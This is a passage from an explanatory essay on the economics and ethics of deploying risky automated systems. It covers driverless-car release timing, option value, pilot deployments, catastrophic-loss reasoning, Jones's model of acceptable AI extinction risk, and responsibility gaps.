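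An uncounted harm changes the conclusion only if it is larger than the estimated gain. At a 1% chance of the large failure, the firm gains $8 million a year, so an overlooked harm of $1 million would still leave a net gain, but one of $10 million would not.

Objections about consent usually limit a deployment. A firm can keep its system away from people who gain nothing from it, or insure them against harm. But insurance is a poor answer when the harm is death, because nobody can compensate the person who died.

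An unlikely failure can still be reason enough not to automate if the damage it could do has no known limit. If the firm can cap the damage, with a separate shutdown system or by automating only a few sites, the risk restricts how the firm should automate but need not stop it from automating.

Doing better than people is also not enough if something else would do better still. Suppose a simpler version of the software only warns the operators of danger. It prevents four of their ten yearly accidents and costs $1 million a year, for a net gain of $3 million. If the warnings fail everywhere at once, the operators carry on working, provided they have not come to depend on them. Full automation is better than this only if

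$13m – *p* × $500m > $3m

so *p* must be below 2%, not 2.6%. At 2.3%, full automation is better than operators working alone but worse than operators with warnings. An objection of this kind defeats full automation without defending the existing arrangement.

### The case for releasing systems early

Demanding that a system be much safer than people also does harm, because people keep getting hurt in the meantime. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated this harm for driverless cars. They compared selling the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

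RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined for American roads:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

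Very few of the lives saved by releasing self-driving cars early come from the first cars, which are barely safer than human drivers. Most come from bringing forward the years when the cars are much safer and more widely used. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer did 5% of the driving, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.1). Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would prevent more than 26,000.

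The result therefore depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars would improve as they drove more miles, so that those released in 2020 would be about 90% safer than people by 2035. They found that waiting could do about as well if cars improved quickly without widespread use, but considered this implausible. Waymo's record makes it more plausible. By June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than people, with a fleet of only about 4,000. Waymo needed public roads to achieve this, but it did not first have to sell millions of cars that were barely better than people. Its record on deaths is still too short to judge.

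Waymo's progress also changes how much harm a delay would do. A regulator that required 75% fewer injury crashes would not have delayed Waymo until 2040. Insisting on perfection now would delay cars that are already much safer than people, which would lead to far more deaths a year than delaying cars that are 10% safer.

Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

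### Backlash and new victims

Early release could also backfire. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and suggested releasing the cars when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

On the figures above, though, a backlash would have to be very likely to make waiting the better choice. Suppose early release might lead to a permanent ban before the cars had saved many lives, while late release carried no such risk. The two policies would save equally many lives on average if

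(1 – chance of a ban) × 1.1 million = 580,000

which gives a chance of 47%. Temporary bans do less damage. China's freeze on new licences after the Wuhan stoppage lasted less than three months.

Early release may also kill people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some period and automated cars would kill 90. If the cars eliminate drunk driving but sometimes misread an unusual scene, they might save 40 of those 100 people and kill 30 others, for a net gain of ten lives. If the cars were 90% safer than human drivers, they would kill ten people, so there could be at most ten new victims, and at least 90 of the original 100 would be saved.

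Someone who cares only about the total harm will not mind who the victims are. If self-driving cars reduce everyone's risk by a tenth, everyone also has a reason to accept them beforehand, when nobody knows who the new victims will be. The objection that the cars harm different people is more serious when the new victims belong to a recognisable group, such as children getting off school buses. It is a good reason to require a larger margin than 10%, but a weak reason to refuse cars that are several times safer than human drivers.

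### The value of waiting

*Option value* is what an organisation gains by delaying or limiting a hard-to-reverse choice until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. Building now rules out preserving the land later, while waiting keeps both choices open.

Suppose the firm in the running example thinks the yearly chance of the large failure is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. Deploying would gain it $8 million a year in the first case and lose it $7 million in the second, for an average gain of $0.5 million, so it would deploy. But if it could learn the true figure by waiting a year, it would deploy only if the chance was 1%, and its average gain in later years would be half of $8 million, or $4 million. On average, waiting would cost it $0.5 million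 in the first year and gain it an extra $3.5 million in every later year.

The comparison uses only averages, so this does not require the firm to dislike risk, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. But it does require the decision to be hard to reverse. If the firm could rehire its operators at no cost, it could deploy immediately and stop if it learned that the chance was 4%.

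Waiting is also justified only if the firm learns something by it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish between information that people can get without going ahead with a project, such as research into the medicinal uses of a forest's plants, and information they can get only by going ahead, such as whether there is oil under the seabed. In the second case, the prospect of learning is a reason to do some drilling rather than wait.

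Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a technology, such as AI, that could spread through the whole economy. In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows.

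In this example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, its potential damage grows with its abilities. A short delay also sacrifices little of the total benefit when the benefits keep growing for a very long time. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the more productive technology should spread faster instead.

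Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they consider is banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. But they warn that the right numbers are very uncertain, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

In the model, society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the advice can change if harms appear only in use. Suppose a technology brings benefits of $1 million a year but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes $4 million of damage a year. Using it for the first year loses $0.2 million on average. But if a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can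 then stop, there is a 70% chance of gaining $1 million in the second year. Trying the technology therefore gains $0.5 million on average over the two years.

If people cannot stop using a technology once they adopt it, a partial trial may be best. If the chance of harm is 25%, full adoption and staying out both gain nothing on average over the two years, while adopting at half scale and expanding only if no harm appears gains about $190,000. In Gans's model, a half-scale trial of a harmful technology has only a 50% chance of revealing the harm, but it leaves people with only half the damage they would be stuck with after full adoption.

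### Starting with one site

The firm in the running example could do something similar by automating one site first. Suppose it has ten equal sites, and both the gains and the cost of the large failure scale with the number it automates. With one automated site, it gains $1.3 million a year and risks $50 million. The break-even probability is

1.3 / 50 = 2.6% a year

which is the same as before, so a pilot does not turn a bad bet into a good one. But it reduces the loss at stake while the firm learns from $500 million to $50 million. If the true chance of the failure is 5% a year, five years of full deployment would lose the firm $60 million on average, and a five-year pilot only $6 million. If the true chance is 1%, the pilot costs the firm the $7.2 million a year that it could have gained from the other nine sites.

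A failure at one site may cost much less than a tenth of what a failure at all ten would, because the other nine can take over its work. If a single-site failure costs only $10 million, the pilot's break-even probability rises to 13%. The pilot can then be worthwhile even if full deployment is not, so its success would not show that the firm should automate the other sites.

How much a firm learns from a pilot depends on what triggers the failure. If a faulty update would stop every site at once, the firm would discover the fault as quickly with one site as with ten. If the trigger is a rare kind of load, the firm would probably encounter it much sooner with ten sites. Some failures happen only at scale. For example, a trial with five driverless taxis would not have overwhelmed Baidu's help line.

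A clean record at one site is weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure, so the firm should do more during the pilot than wait for problems. It could simulate the shared fault, measure how long people take to restore the service, and decide in advance what would make it stop. Regulators can also work in stages. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that they revise their rules for new technologies as they learn, instead of trying to settle everything at the start.

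### When expected loss is a poor guide

Expected loss works well for ordinary accidents, because a firm that has about ten a year can pay for them out of its income. It works less well for a loss the firm would not survive. A bet that triples a gambler's money half the time and takes all of it the other half increases the money by 50% per round on average. But someone who bets everything ten times in a row has only one chance in 1,024 of having any money left. The average is high because it includes that small chance of a very large win. Similarly, a society cannot make up for a catastrophe with later gains if nobody survives it.

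Expected loss is also hard to use when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a system has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, a 0.5% chance of causing $2 billion, a 0.25% chance of causing $4 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a third each time the loss doubled, the total would never exceed $30 million. Nobody can tell from a record of ordinary accidents which pattern is right.

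In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change. He showed that if the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, the expected loss can be infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Other economists, including William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, objected that this depends on extreme assumptions, in particular that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. An infinite expected loss would also be useless as a guide, because it would justify spending everything on preventing one danger and leave nothing for the others.

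A limit on losses makes the expected loss finite, as the critics say, but the decision may then depend entirely on the limit. If the system in the example could never cause more than $1 billion of harm, its expected loss would be $10 million a year, and a firm that gained $13 million from it would deploy it. Raising the limit to $2 billion would double the expected loss to $20 million, and the firm would no longer deploy the system. An organisation that cannot estimate the probability of extreme losses therefore has a strong reason to restrict what its system can reach.

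People also disagree about whether deaths in a catastrophe should count for more than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. A disaster that kills 500 people can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, which 500 separate accidents do not. An analyst can include these additional effects in the total harm from the failure, but giving each death extra weight as well would count those effects twice.

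Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a system would prevent 12 deaths a year in ordinary accidents but cause an average of five a year in rare disasters. A regulator that counted each disaster death as three would compare 15 with 12 and reject the system, and on average seven more people would die each year than if the system were used. Some people may accept this because they dread disasters, but they should know how many more deaths to expect.

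### How much risk of extinction would be worth taking

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could make people much richer but might also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for such gains. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists often describe with a number, *γ*. When someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of an extra dollar falls by half if *γ* is 1, three-quarters if it is 2, and seven-eighths if it is 3.

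In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With a *γ* of 1, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With a *γ* of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to use AI at all for either value of *γ*. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up".

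A second model avoids having to guess the risk. It assumes that society takes a single chance of extinction when it adopts AI, and calculates the highest chance worth accepting:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

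When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk. On Jones's figures, an average American's current consumption gives them 6 units of well-being a year, and no amount could give them more than 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, moving to 7 would be worth a risk of up to 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk.

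Longer lives make a larger risk acceptable because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does as people get richer. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, average life expectancy would double to 200 years. With a *γ* of 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and he notes that this view would lead to lower limits on risk. His second model includes only two choices, adopting AI immediately or never adopting it. If safety research could halve the risk within ten years, waiting might be better than either choice, even when the present risk is below the limit.

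An AI developer may reply that waiting is pointless because a rival will release a similar system anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe would harm both, whoever caused it. Because that harm counts equally against racing and waiting, it cancels out of each developer's choice, and even enormous harm does not stop the race.

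But a developer can leave the catastrophe out of its decision only if holding back would not make it less likely. If each system had an independent 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, releasing both would create a 19% risk, compared with 10% for releasing one. The rival might also hold back under an agreement. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and having the winner share the gains, which would give both less reason to hurry.

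### Imposing risk on other people

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to judging risks only by their total. He argues that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, and that others may override this right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

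Suppose automated taxis cut passenger deaths from 70 to 40 a year but increase pedestrian deaths from 30 to 40. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrians are a third more likely to die. Those who never use the taxis could reasonably object to bearing more risk for the passengers' benefit, even if the firm proved its figures correct.

A defender of cost-benefit analysis would reply that a regulator that bans the taxis is also responsible for deaths. Thirty passengers a year would die who could have lived, and they matter as much as the ten pedestrians, even though nobody will ever know their names. Not all of them consented to the danger of human drivers, either.

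This reply is a good answer to anyone who regards the existing risk as morally neutral, but it does not show that the firm should leave pedestrians worse off. The firm might be able to remove the extra danger by making the taxis drive more slowly on crowded streets, though journeys would take longer. The fairness objection would then be a reason to limit the deployment rather than abandon it. The objection is much stronger if the people at risk gain nothing, cannot avoid the danger, and would still be worse off after every practical change to the system.

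Waymo's record shows little sign of such a trade so far. Researchers found no type of crash that was significantly more common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers.

### When nobody seems responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* created by machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

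A firm that cannot predict a particular failure can still be responsible for knowingly deploying a system whose failures it cannot predict, just as someone who keeps a tiger is responsible if it escapes, however unexpectedly. The law can also make the firm pay without proof that anyone was careless.

Compensation does not give victims everything they may want. The family of someone killed by a drunk driver can see the driver punished, whereas a payment from a software company may feel like a business expense. But suppose human operators would kill 100 people a year, and an automated system would kill 20 but leave nobody to blame. Choosing the human operators so that there is someone to blame would mean 80 more deaths a year. It would be better to deploy the system on condition that the firm accepts liability in advance, keeps records that outside investigators can examine, and has enough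 money or insurance to pay.
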